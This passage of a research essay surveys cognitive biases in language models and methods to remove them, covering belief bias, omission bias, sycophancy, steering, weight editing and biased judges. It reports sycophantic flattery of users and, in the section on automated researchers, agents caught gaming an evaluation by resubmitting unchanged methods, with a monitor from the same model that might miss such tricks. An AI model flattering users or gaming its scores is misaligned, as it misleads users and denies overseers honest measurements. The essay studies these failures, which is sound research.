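Lampinen and colleagues wrote new reasoning problems, since models might have memorised old ones, and gave them to people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The easiest problems were comparisons, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models did well on these whether or not the correct completion was believable. Both did worse on syllogisms, and all the models, like people, were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. As in Evans's experiment, the main error was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable.

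The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The right cards are D and 7, because only a D without a 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D and 3, and in one earlier study even academic mathematicians were right less than half the time. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

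The models also did better with realistic rules, but the large ones generally outperformed the people. People tended to err by picking the two cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often picked a card like F, to which the rule does not apply. Larger models were more accurate overall but not always less affected by the content. Prompting a strong model to write out its reasoning first sometimes reduced this effect.

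Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for this bias. The models may have copied it from people's faulty inferences in the training text, or they may have developed it independently, because most sentences in that text are believable and a model predicts them better if it assigns believable sentences a higher probability. If the bias comes from prediction, removing every human error from the training text would not eliminate it.

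Some narrow systems do avoid the bias. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition, tested whether systems can judge syllogisms by their logic alone. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

The content effect measures how much believability influences the answers. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a network trained on syllogisms generated from logical rules, with a penalty for bias. The network reached 100% accuracy with no content effect on three of the four subtasks. On the hardest, which mixed irrelevant premises into arguments in several languages, it had an accuracy of 89.06% and a content effect of 2.89, which gave it a score of only about 38 out of 100.

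A neural network can therefore judge syllogisms without measurable belief bias, but this one did nothing else. Its makers could generate as many correct examples as they liked from the rules that determine the right answer, but nobody has such rules for repair times or medical advice.

### Where models get their biases

Engineers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge amount of text, and in fine-tuning, it learns to behave as an assistant from a much smaller set of examples or ratings. Itzhak and colleagues tested which stage produces the biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instructions that other researchers had used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each model on each set three times, with different random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. If the biases came from the instructions,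 models fine-tuned on the same set should have had similar scores.

The scores were more alike among models with the same pretraining than among models with the same instructions. The silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by instructions. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

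Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of biases, but their evidence suggests that fine-tuning also contributes a lot. The models grouped only loosely by pretraining, with a silhouette score of 0.104. Before fine-tuning, they had almost no bias on the measures for which the paper gives scores at both stages. On one measure of belief bias, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most models kept the direction of bias typical of their pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues explain that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily miss this tendency.

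Research on moral advice attributes an even larger role to fine-tuning. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. They gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). In the 13 dilemmas where following a moral rule conflicted with achieving the best outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In the other nine, which set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people.

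The models' altruism also depended on whether it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people, where the altruistic choice is to do nothing and stay. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

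Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same preference for inaction. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so they could give opposite advice on the same dilemma depending on whether the question was about staying or leaving. People hardly had this bias. According to 404 Media, their answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

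The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. This does not contradict Itzhak and colleagues, who compared broad profiles of 32 biases in older and smaller models. But it fits poorly with Sotala's remark, because Llama did start without these biases and acquired them while its makers were trying to make it behave well.

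Tests of this kind have weaknesses. *OMIT the Action* (2026) criticises Cheung and colleagues for using only 13 paired dilemmas and few families of models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change a model's moral judgement, so they reject earlier conclusions about the moral views of language models. Giving advice that depends on such labels is itself a fault in a model, whatever its moral views are.

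### Whether longer reasoning helps

Newer "reasoning models" write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. If a model's biases come from too little computation, longer reasoning should reduce them. People show a similar pattern. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the slowest 15% of participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on the Wason task, did better than chance with realistic rules, while the participants as a whole did not.

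Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the idea on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. He took 30 managerial decisions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. He gave the models each version of each decision ten times, and allowed the reasoning models up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning. He also tested models with no reasoning where they allowed it. The experiment took 12,350 calls.

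The reasoning models were no less biased than the versions that answered directly. Their scores were on average 0.031 further from zero, in either direction, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.157). The size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as it used more tokens.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' mean score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards an arbitrary number | +0.163 (0.111 to 0.215) |
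| Framing | Change their choice with the wording | −0.336 (−0.403 to −0.245) |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 (−0.914 to 0.031) |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 (−0.249 to −0.043) |
| Escalation of commitment | Put more into a failing project | −0.070 (−0.119 to −0.031) |
| Availability | Judge by examples that come easily to mind | −0.035 (−0.068 to 0.005) |

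Only anchoring had an effect in the same direction as in people. Its score corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Framing had the opposite effect from the one seen in people, which is still a bias because the wording should make no difference. After correction for the number of biases tested, only these two results were statistically significant.

Loss aversion scores are harder to interpret. Kraishan treats a score of zero as unbiased, but he also says that a reasoner who maximised the average payoff would score below zero on these questions. By that standard, a negative score could indicate good reasoning. He hypothesises that training may have taught the models to give answers that sound rational.

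Kraishan's experiment covered a narrower range of reasoning lengths than its token limits suggest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged more than 1,000 even when asked for no reasoning. The results do not extend beyond about 3,400 tokens, far fewer than the 16,384 that Fan and colleagues allowed. The models also date from 2025, so the flagship models of autumn 2026 may behave differently.

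Other studies differ on which human biases have shrunk. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the expected mistakes on classic psychological tests. That may be real progress, but the tests appear in many books and web pages, so a model could recognise one and answer correctly while still having the bias. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested many models for eight biases. According to Kraishan's summary, the answers matched the human bias in 18% to 57% of cases, and two reasoning models were less affected by framing than the others but did no better on other biases.

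Anchoring has been the most persistent bias, framing has either weakened or reversed, and omission bias was stronger in the models than in people. The tendency to answer "no" and the sensitivity to labels seem to occur only in models, as do some older errors. For example, many of GPT-3.5's mistakes on the classic tests were not biases in the human sense, because the model reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong answer, or reasoned incorrectly and then gave a right one.

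### Sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. If a user writes that she believes a bridge opened in 1932, a sycophantic model becomes more likely to agree, whatever the true date. This fits the definition of a bias if her opinion is not good evidence. If she is the engineer who built the bridge, the model should give her opinion some weight, and it is biased only if it gives her opinion too much.

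The usual explanation is the part of fine-tuning in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) says more generally that such training amplifies biases because the raters have biases too.

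Socially motivated belief in people and the similar fault in language models can both arise where approval brings a reward that accuracy does not. In Sotala's account, evolution favoured people whose beliefs won them allies. Training favours answers that please the raters, so a language model can acquire the fault even though it doesn't need allies.

The comparison fails when there is no one to please. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, people thought better of themselves even in private, so their beliefs had changed as well as what they told others. A model can be tested similarly by asking it about the bridge in a new conversation, without mentioning the user's opinion. If it now gives the right date, it had the correct information all along and was only agreeing with the user, which is closer to flattery than to self-deception. The human bias also usually flatters the person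 who has it, while a sycophantic model flatters the user.

### When a bias is worth keeping

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued that biased minds can make better inferences, which challenges the assumption made so far that a mind is better off without its biases. One of their examples is a rule of thumb called take-the-best. To decide which of two cities is larger, it uses the most informative clue that distinguishes them, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and ignores all the others. When there are few examples to learn from, this can predict better than a method that weighs every clue.

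The reason is a standard result in statistics. Let *t* be the true value, such as the usual length of a certain repair, and let *y* = *t* + *e* be the length of the next one, where *e* is chance variation with a mean of zero. An estimate *x* depends on which past repairs the assistant happens to have seen. If *m* is the average of *x* over all such samples, the expected squared error is

E[(x − y)²] = (m − t)² + E[(x − m)²] + E[e²].

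These three terms are the squared bias, the variance and the noise. No other terms remain because *x* − *m* and *e* both average zero and are independent of each other. A reasoner cannot reduce the noise but can often accept some bias in exchange for a lower variance.

Ignoring noise, suppose the assistant's estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 9, so its expected squared error is also 9. If the assistant averages this estimate with a fixed guess that is off by 4 days, the result is off by 2 days on average, for a squared bias of 4. The original estimate now has half the weight, so the variance falls to a quarter, or 2.25. The total error is 6.25, so the biased estimate is better. If the assistant sees more repairs and the variance of its own estimate drops to 1, the unbiased error is 1 and the error with the guess is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The two methods are equally good when the variance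 of the assistant's own estimate is 16/3, or about 5.3.

The assistant can also give the guess partial weight. The best weight is *v*/(*v* + 16), where *v* is the variance of the assistant's own estimate. This is 36% when the variance is 9 and about 6% when it is 1, so the ideal change is to weaken the bias gradually as the assistant gains experience. The formula assumes that the assistant knows roughly how large the guess's error is but not its direction. If it also knew the direction, it could correct the guess.

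Biases can also save effort. Falk Lieder, one of the researchers on the omission-bias study, and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which looks for the procedure that best balances the quality of its results against the computation it requires. It can explain anchoring in people. Someone who starts from a given number and adjusts it step by step should stop when the next step is unlikely to improve the estimate enough to justify the effort. The resulting estimate is usually biased toward the starting number, but stopping there may still be the best use of limited time.

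This directly challenges the first premise of the argument for self-modification, that human reasoning has correctable faults. But even if people stop adjusting at the right moment for a human brain, a mind that can compute with less effort should keep adjusting for longer. Sotala made the same point when he suggested that a digital mind could rewrite its algorithms to suit its growing computing resources.

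The defence also applies less well to language models. *CogBias* (2026) attributes their biases to statistical patterns in the training data, and contrasts these with human rules of thumb shaped by evolution and limited resources. If a model has copied anchoring from human text, the bias need not save it any effort. Kraishan found that anchoring did not weaken with longer reasoning, at least over the short range he tested, which fits this explanation.

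Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, raise a different objection, that removing a bias can require a judgement about which decision is right. Suppose a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians if it goes straight on and one if it turns. To remove its bias towards inaction, somebody has to decide that it should turn. Dentella and colleagues also defend some framing effects in people, since a doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may be taking the alternatives into account. Their argument is strong where people disagree about which decision is right, but much weaker for a model whose advice changes when "stay" replaces "leave" in the question.

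Whether to remove a bias therefore depends on the problem and on whether the improvement justifies the extra computation. An assistant may do well to keep its crude guess after seeing five repairs, but it should give that guess very little weight after seeing five hundred. The premises of a syllogism alone determine whether its conclusion follows, so a reasoner with time to check the logic gains nothing by consulting its beliefs. Reducing omission bias improves the advice only if someone has already decided when it is right to cause one harm to prevent another, so more data and computation are not enough.

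## Removing a bias from one's own reasoning

To remove one of its biases, a system has to notice the bias, find its cause, change that, and check that nothing else got worse. For example, the household assistant may underestimate repair times because a line in its scaffold ignores the wait for spare parts. The assistant can rewrite that line. But if the tendency is in the model itself, there is no such line to rewrite. After any change, the assistant should check its other estimates, because a model that has learned to add two days to boiler repairs may also add them to jobs that don't need them.

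### Noticing a bias and finding its source

Language models can detect some of their biases more easily than people can. A model can answer the same question with and without a fact such as an applicant's sex, whereas an employer who has learned that fact can't judge the applicant again without knowing it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for 65 yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and promotions. Each decision had eight versions, covering two sexes and four races, and a blinded version that mentioned neither. They measured how far a model leaned towards "yes" in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Including the person's sex and race shifted the answer by an average of 1.34 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 in GPT-4.1.

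This comparison reveals a bias only if it is triggered by a fact that can be removed. The assistant's low estimates of repair time don't depend on any such fact, so it needs to check them against a record of how long repairs took.

Researchers often look for the source of a bias by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. The first probes in *CogBias* distinguished biased from unbiased conditions with more than 99% accuracy, but they were detecting an instruction to think carefully that appeared only in the unbiased prompts. Accuracy was still 97.8% with more closely matched prompts. However, these prompts differed in whether they encouraged the model to trust a rule of thumb, so the probes may again have detected a difference in wording instead of the bias.

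Changing a suspected part of a model and observing the effect gives better evidence of what causes a bias. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports that sycophancy depends mainly on one table of weights in ten of eleven open models, which range from 1 to 14 billion weights. Shrinking the dominant direction of that table reduced sycophancy, and amplifying it increased sycophancy. Anchoring may be harder to correct because it may depend partly on how confident a model is in its answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with little confidence give way to it even when they are accurate. If so, teaching a model more facts would not cure its anchoring.

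### Instructions and blinded copies

A system can try to change a bias at several levels, and the level determines how long the correction lasts.

| Means | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to itself | The text the model reads | While the instruction stays in the prompt |
| Steering | Hidden states, as the model runs | While the scaffold keeps applying it |
| Retraining | Weights, through an optimizer | Until later training alters the behaviour |
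| Weight editing | Weights, by a formula | Until later training alters the behaviour |

Instructions are easy to give and undo, but they often don't have the intended effect. Christian and Mazor told their models not to discriminate, to ignore sex and race, or to answer as if they did not know them. Differences between groups shrank somewhat, but the answers moved further from those the models gave when blinded to sex and race. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know this information raised its average distance from its blinded answers from 3.85 to 9.24, and Qwen's from 1.34 to 5.46. The models also became more likely to say "yes" to anyone.

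People have the same difficulty, and show hindsight bias even when experimenters tell them to set the outcome aside or pay them to do so. A model can instead remove the facts and send the question to a fresh copy of itself, so that those facts cannot influence the copy's answer. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool to do this, but the models used it in only 24% to 30% of cases when told to ignore sex and race, and hardly ever when told not to discriminate. A third of GPT-4.1's messages to its copy still revealed the person's sex through a pronoun. When the researchers supplied properly blinded answers themselves, the models mostly adopted them and became much less sycophantic, though in a minority of cases a model still sided with the user after seeing the blinded answer.

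Other instructions have helped with one bias and made another worse. In *CogBias*, prompts against bias improved the models' score for ignoring the order of options by 40.5%, but lowered their accuracy on judgement tasks such as anchoring by 4.4%. Kraishan asked models to restate the anchor before answering, and anchoring fell on all five questions. However, it rose in DeepSeek-V3, and the overall effect could be due to chance.

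People can improve an estimate by making several and averaging them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a version of this on language models, including several from autumn 2026. In one experiment, asking the models to attach a weight to each estimate raised their average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points and widened the gap between two framings of the same question by 3.88 points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 point, so the harm came from asking for the weights rather than from using them. In an earlier part of the study, only one of 45 planned tests confirmed an effect larger than the minimum Jhang had declared meaningful, and that effect was an increase in error.

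According to *DeFrame* (2026), existing methods usually reduce harmful answers overall, but often leave the difference between two framings unchanged or widen it. *DeFrame* narrowed the difference by having the model consider the framing, write guidelines for itself and revise its answer. To reduce stereotyping, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that reduce prejudice in people for use by language models. Training combined with revision, and revision alone, ranked highest among the methods they compared. The approach also reduced bias by up to 14.8% on kinds of prejudice it had not targeted.

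### Retraining on corrected examples

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) addresses the tendency to project recent trends too far, which is closely related to the bias in Sotala's example of the growing company. Earlier researchers had found that telling models to be rational made little difference to this tendency.

Their first test used artificial series of numbers in which each value depends on the one before. Leaving aside a constant, the rule is

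xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + e,

where e is chance variation with a mean of zero. The best forecast is therefore ρxₜ. If ρ is 0, the latest value says nothing about the next one, and a good forecaster ignores it. To measure overreaction, Gao and colleagues plotted each forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) against the forecaster's latest revision. The slope should be zero. For Qwen3-32B it was −0.456 when ρ was 0, which means that a forecast raised by 1 tended to overshoot by an extra 0.456.

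The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples in which the answer was the mathematically expected value. They used LoRA, which reduces the risk of damaging other abilities by leaving the original weights unchanged during training and training small additional matrices, and merged these into the model at the end. The slope on new series shrank to −0.073, which is not reliably different from zero. When ρ was 1, it shrank from −0.260 to −0.027.

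The second test used monthly returns of large American companies. Gao and colleagues trained the model on returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024. The weight it gave to the latest month's return changed from 0.394 to −0.120, so a higher recent return now slightly lowered its forecast. The model had clearly stopped extrapolating from the latest return, but it is harder to tell whether −0.120 is the right weight because nobody can observe a share's true expected return. In both tests, the new problems had the same form as the training examples, so the results don't show whether the model became less prone to extrapolate in a conversation about house prices.

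### Steering the hidden states

Steering changes a model's hidden states without changing its weights. A researcher picks a concept, computes a direction for it from contrasting examples, and adds that direction to the hidden states while the model generates text (*From Weights to Activations*, 2026). In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied steering to belief bias. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms covering every combination of valid or invalid logic and believable or unbelievable content. Their direction v is the average difference between hidden states that led to correct judgements and those that led to judgements swayed by content. The steered state is h + αv, where h is the original hidden state and α sets the steering strength.

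| Model | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8%, no gain | 17.5, no gain |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

These are the best results over a range of strengths, and the best α was positive for some models and negative for others. Two of the eight models did not respond to steering. A refined method, which chooses the sign of α for each argument by looking up similar arguments, helped with such models and raised accuracy by up to 15 points. Steering did little harm to general language ability and partly carried over to other reasoning tasks.

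*CogBias* found larger side effects. Steering reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than one point on average across 25 other tests, but Qwen2.5-72B lost 19 points when the steering targeted judgement biases. Steering along random directions, as a control, reduced bias nearly as much; the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from disturbing the model in general, in which case the learned directions are weak evidence of what produces the bias.

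A researcher can also make steering permanent by applying at full strength the edit that Fan and colleagues' model made to itself at layer 8. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering? Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal* (2026) examines how well such edits survive later training. It reports that the old behaviour can return while the edit is still in place, so a system that checks only whether its correction is still there may miss the relapse.

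### Subtracting sycophancy from the weights

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, looks for a direction in a model's weights instead of its hidden states. Its method, contrastive weight steering, builds on *Editing models with task arithmetic*, which treats the change fine-tuning makes to a model's weights as something that can be added or subtracted.

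The researchers first have a model answer simple questions twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction to be the opposite. They delete the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA. Let θ be the original weights, θ₊ those of the sycophantic copy and θ₋ those of the other. The corrected model is

θ − k(θ₊ − θ₋),

where k sets the strength of the correction.

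A hypothetical model with two weights, both 0.50, shows why the method needs two copies. Suppose the sycophantic training moves the weights to 0.55 and 0.54, and the opposite training moves them to 0.55 and 0.48. The first weight rose equally in both copies because both learned the style of the training answers. The copies differ by 0 in the first weight and 0.06 in the second, so subtracting this difference with k = 1 gives the corrected model weights of 0.50 and 0.44. If the researchers had only reversed the sycophantic training, the first weight would have dropped to 0.45, needlessly changing the model's style.

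The main finding is that weight steering often generalises further than steering hidden states. The researchers describe hidden-state steering as surprisingly weak on questions unlike those in training, while weight steering changed what the answers claimed as well as their tone. They also trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user suggests an answer that is always right, then tested it on problems in which the suggestion was always wrong. Such training teaches a model to copy the user. Weight steering partly reversed side effects like this while keeping the skill that the fine-tuning had taught.

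The tests for damage were narrow multiple-choice questions, so other abilities may have suffered unnoticed. A reader informally tried the method on a different trait, the importance a model gives to authority, starting with a model of 0.6 billion weights. The reader scored each method on how well it changed the trait without side effects. Weight steering scored 19.03 and a carefully written prompt scored 17.36, but eight methods that alter hidden states scored higher than both. Weight steering's advantage over those methods may depend on the trait and the test.

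A model could in principle remove a bias from itself this way, since it writes its own training answers. But it must be able to produce both biased and unbiased answers on request. If it anchors in both sets of answers, the anchoring cancels out of θ₊ − θ₋, as the writing style does, and the correction doesn't remove it.

### Automated researchers with ten targets

People chose the method in these trials. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) selected ten failures and let AI agents choose how to correct them. Sycophancy, social bias and concealing uncertainty are the closest to reasoning biases, and the others include deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

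The agents started with a survey of earlier research, a definition of the behaviour to fix, and the benchmarks' names and the model's current scores on them. They shared a forum and a table of results. For each method, they could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and they could keep trying methods for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade them from using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

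A separate program scored each retrained model by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth scored zero. The program disqualified methods that clearly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had no information about, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

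The agents made progress on all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to the hidden benchmark. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On deception they averaged 85%, while methods from experienced researchers averaged 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Sycophancy was hard to reduce, and the agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap in two baseline runs for testing parts of the system. Nearly all their methods for reducing it trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

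The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours, the retrained version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released.

None of these systems corrected itself unaided. One model repaired another, and people had already noticed the faults, defined them and built the tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target when a failure has no benchmark. A bias that nobody has described is such a failure. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Opus 4.8, so it might overlook a trick for the same reason that an agent judged it acceptable.

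### When the judge shares the bias

The paper originally stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version refers only to benchmarks or evaluations fixed in advance. This weaker wording is more accurate because language models grade some of the benchmarks and can have the bias they are supposed to detect.

Suppose a bias makes 40 of a model's 200 answers wrong and the other 160 are right. A judge, perhaps another copy of the model, grades the answers but shares the bias on 30 of the 40, so it accepts those 30 wrong answers and rejects the other 10. An edit that corrects all 40 raises true accuracy from 80% to 100%, but the judge counts 10 repairs and 30 new errors. Its measure of accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, so it rejects the edit. It would give a perfect score to a much worse edit that corrected only the 10 answers it had rejected.

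More generally, if a bias spoils n answers and the judge shares it on s of them, a complete correction changes the judge's count of right answers by

(n − s) − s = n − 2s.

The judge therefore approves the correction only if it shares the bias on fewer than half of the spoiled answers. Testing 20,000 answers instead of 200 would not help, because n and s grow together.

People tend to think they are less biased than others. Emily Pronin and colleagues described this "bias blind spot" in 2002. One explanation is that people look for bias by examining their own thoughts, where a biased judgement feels like any other. A model that reviews its own answer for bias has the same difficulty, because the weights that produced the answer also produce the review.

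Models that act as judges may also favour their own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. This preference is a bias only where the text is no better than the alternatives, and a strong model's text often is better. But it could distort self-modification if the unedited model compares its own answers with those of an edited copy and marks the copy down merely for sounding different.

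In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that the field responded by making nearly all new systems rely on some outside signal, such as the result of running code or looking up a source. One study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, found that revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Revision did less to make the translations faithful, and drew them towards the reviser's own way of writing. Another found that unaided revision still helps somewhat when a model can recheck explicit requirements, such as a word limit, but helps less when it has to reconsider an open-ended argument.

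### Judges from outside

The obvious remedy is to compare answers with facts that the system did not produce. If someone knows the correct answers to a random 50 of the 200 questions, they will find about 10 wrong answers from the model before the edit and none after it, whatever the biased judge's verdict. Gao and colleagues used such facts when they trained on actual share returns, and the household assistant can use repair bills. But for some judgements the facts become available only years later, and for omission bias they never do.

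A judge that is built differently doesn't need such a record. If a second judge shares the bias on only 10 of the 40 answers, n − 2s is +20 and it approves the edit. But judges from different companies can still share a bias. In *CogBias*, models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba picked the first option on a list in 79.0%, 77.1% and 77.6% of cases, where chance would give 36.8%. In Kraishan's experiment, four of the six biases had the same direction in every model. A panel of such judges could all agree on a wrong answer. Before relying on a second judge, a system would need to test it on questions with known answers to see whether it makes the same mistakes.

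The third reply is to work on tasks where a program can check the result. Chen, Wang and Qu rank sources of feedback, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top and a model's self-assessment at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the feedback ranks highest. A program can check whether a syllogism is valid, so a system could remove its belief bias on syllogisms, and the improvement might spread to medical advice. Valentino and colleagues found only partial transfer to other reasoning problems, which also had known answers. To check its medical advice, the system would again have to rely on a judge that might share its bias.

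## Reasoning by formal logic and probability

If a system followed explicit rules of inference at every step, anyone could check its steps against the rules, and it would depend less on a judge that might share its biases. Logic has rules for what follows from given premises, and probability theory has rules for how strongly to believe something on incomplete evidence. Language models can already use both through tools. The household assistant can send a calculation to a statistics program, or a proof to a checker, and read the result. But it still uses its ordinary judgement to decide what to send and how to interpret the result. To reason formally throughout, it would have to make those decisions by rule as well.

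### Bayes' rule

Suppose that 1% of the people who take a medical test are ill, and that 90% of the ill and 9% of the healthy test positive. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 891 also test positive. Only 90 of the 981 people who test positive are ill, so the chance that a person with a positive result is ill is about 9%. In 1982 the physician David Eddy reported that most doctors he had asked about a very similar case answered about 75%. They had apparently considered the accuracy of the test but neglected the base rate, which is the share of all the people tested who are ill.

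Bayes' rule gives the right answer for any such case. Let P(H) be the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E arrives, and P(H | E) its probability afterwards. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0981, or about 0.092, where 0.0981 is the share of all people who test positive.

One argument for obeying the rules of probability is that breaking them can cost money. Someone who thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely, and that no rain is also 60% likely, should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Whatever the weather, that person spends $1.20 and gets back $1.

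The rules don't supply the numbers they need. If the patient came to the doctor with symptoms, the right base rate may be 10% instead of 1%, and the same positive result then means a 53% chance of illness. An assistant that calls a Bayes calculator will get the arithmetic right, but it can still choose the wrong base rate.

### The cost of exact inference

A real diagnosis involves many symptoms, tests and possible illnesses. A complete probability table for 30 yes-or-no variables needs an entry for each of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) combinations, and each additional variable doubles that number. No hospital has enough patients to fill in such a table from its records.

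A Bayesian network is a much more compact way to store the same information. It records only how each variable depends on its direct causes. If no variable has more than three direct causes, each needs at most eight numbers, one for each combination of its causes' values, so 30 variables need at most 240 numbers. This works because most things in the world do not affect each other directly.

But a compact network can still be very slow to answer questions. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof uses a type of logic puzzle in which the task is to find out whether any choice of true and false for a set of letters satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Cooper showed how to turn any such puzzle into a network. Each letter becomes a coin toss, each condition becomes a variable that depends on its letters, and a final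 variable is true only if every condition holds. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly compute exact probabilities in every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows how to do that.

Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists, though nobody has proved it. They are even less certain how slow the best method must be. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long these puzzles must take. Even if experts confirm the result, it would not by itself make exact inference fast enough for large networks.

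Cooper's result concerns the worst case, and exact inference is easy in many useful networks. If the connections between variables form a tree, with only one path between any two, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables. A system can therefore reason exactly about some problems, but it may be unable to do so for the next one.

### How approximation brings errors back

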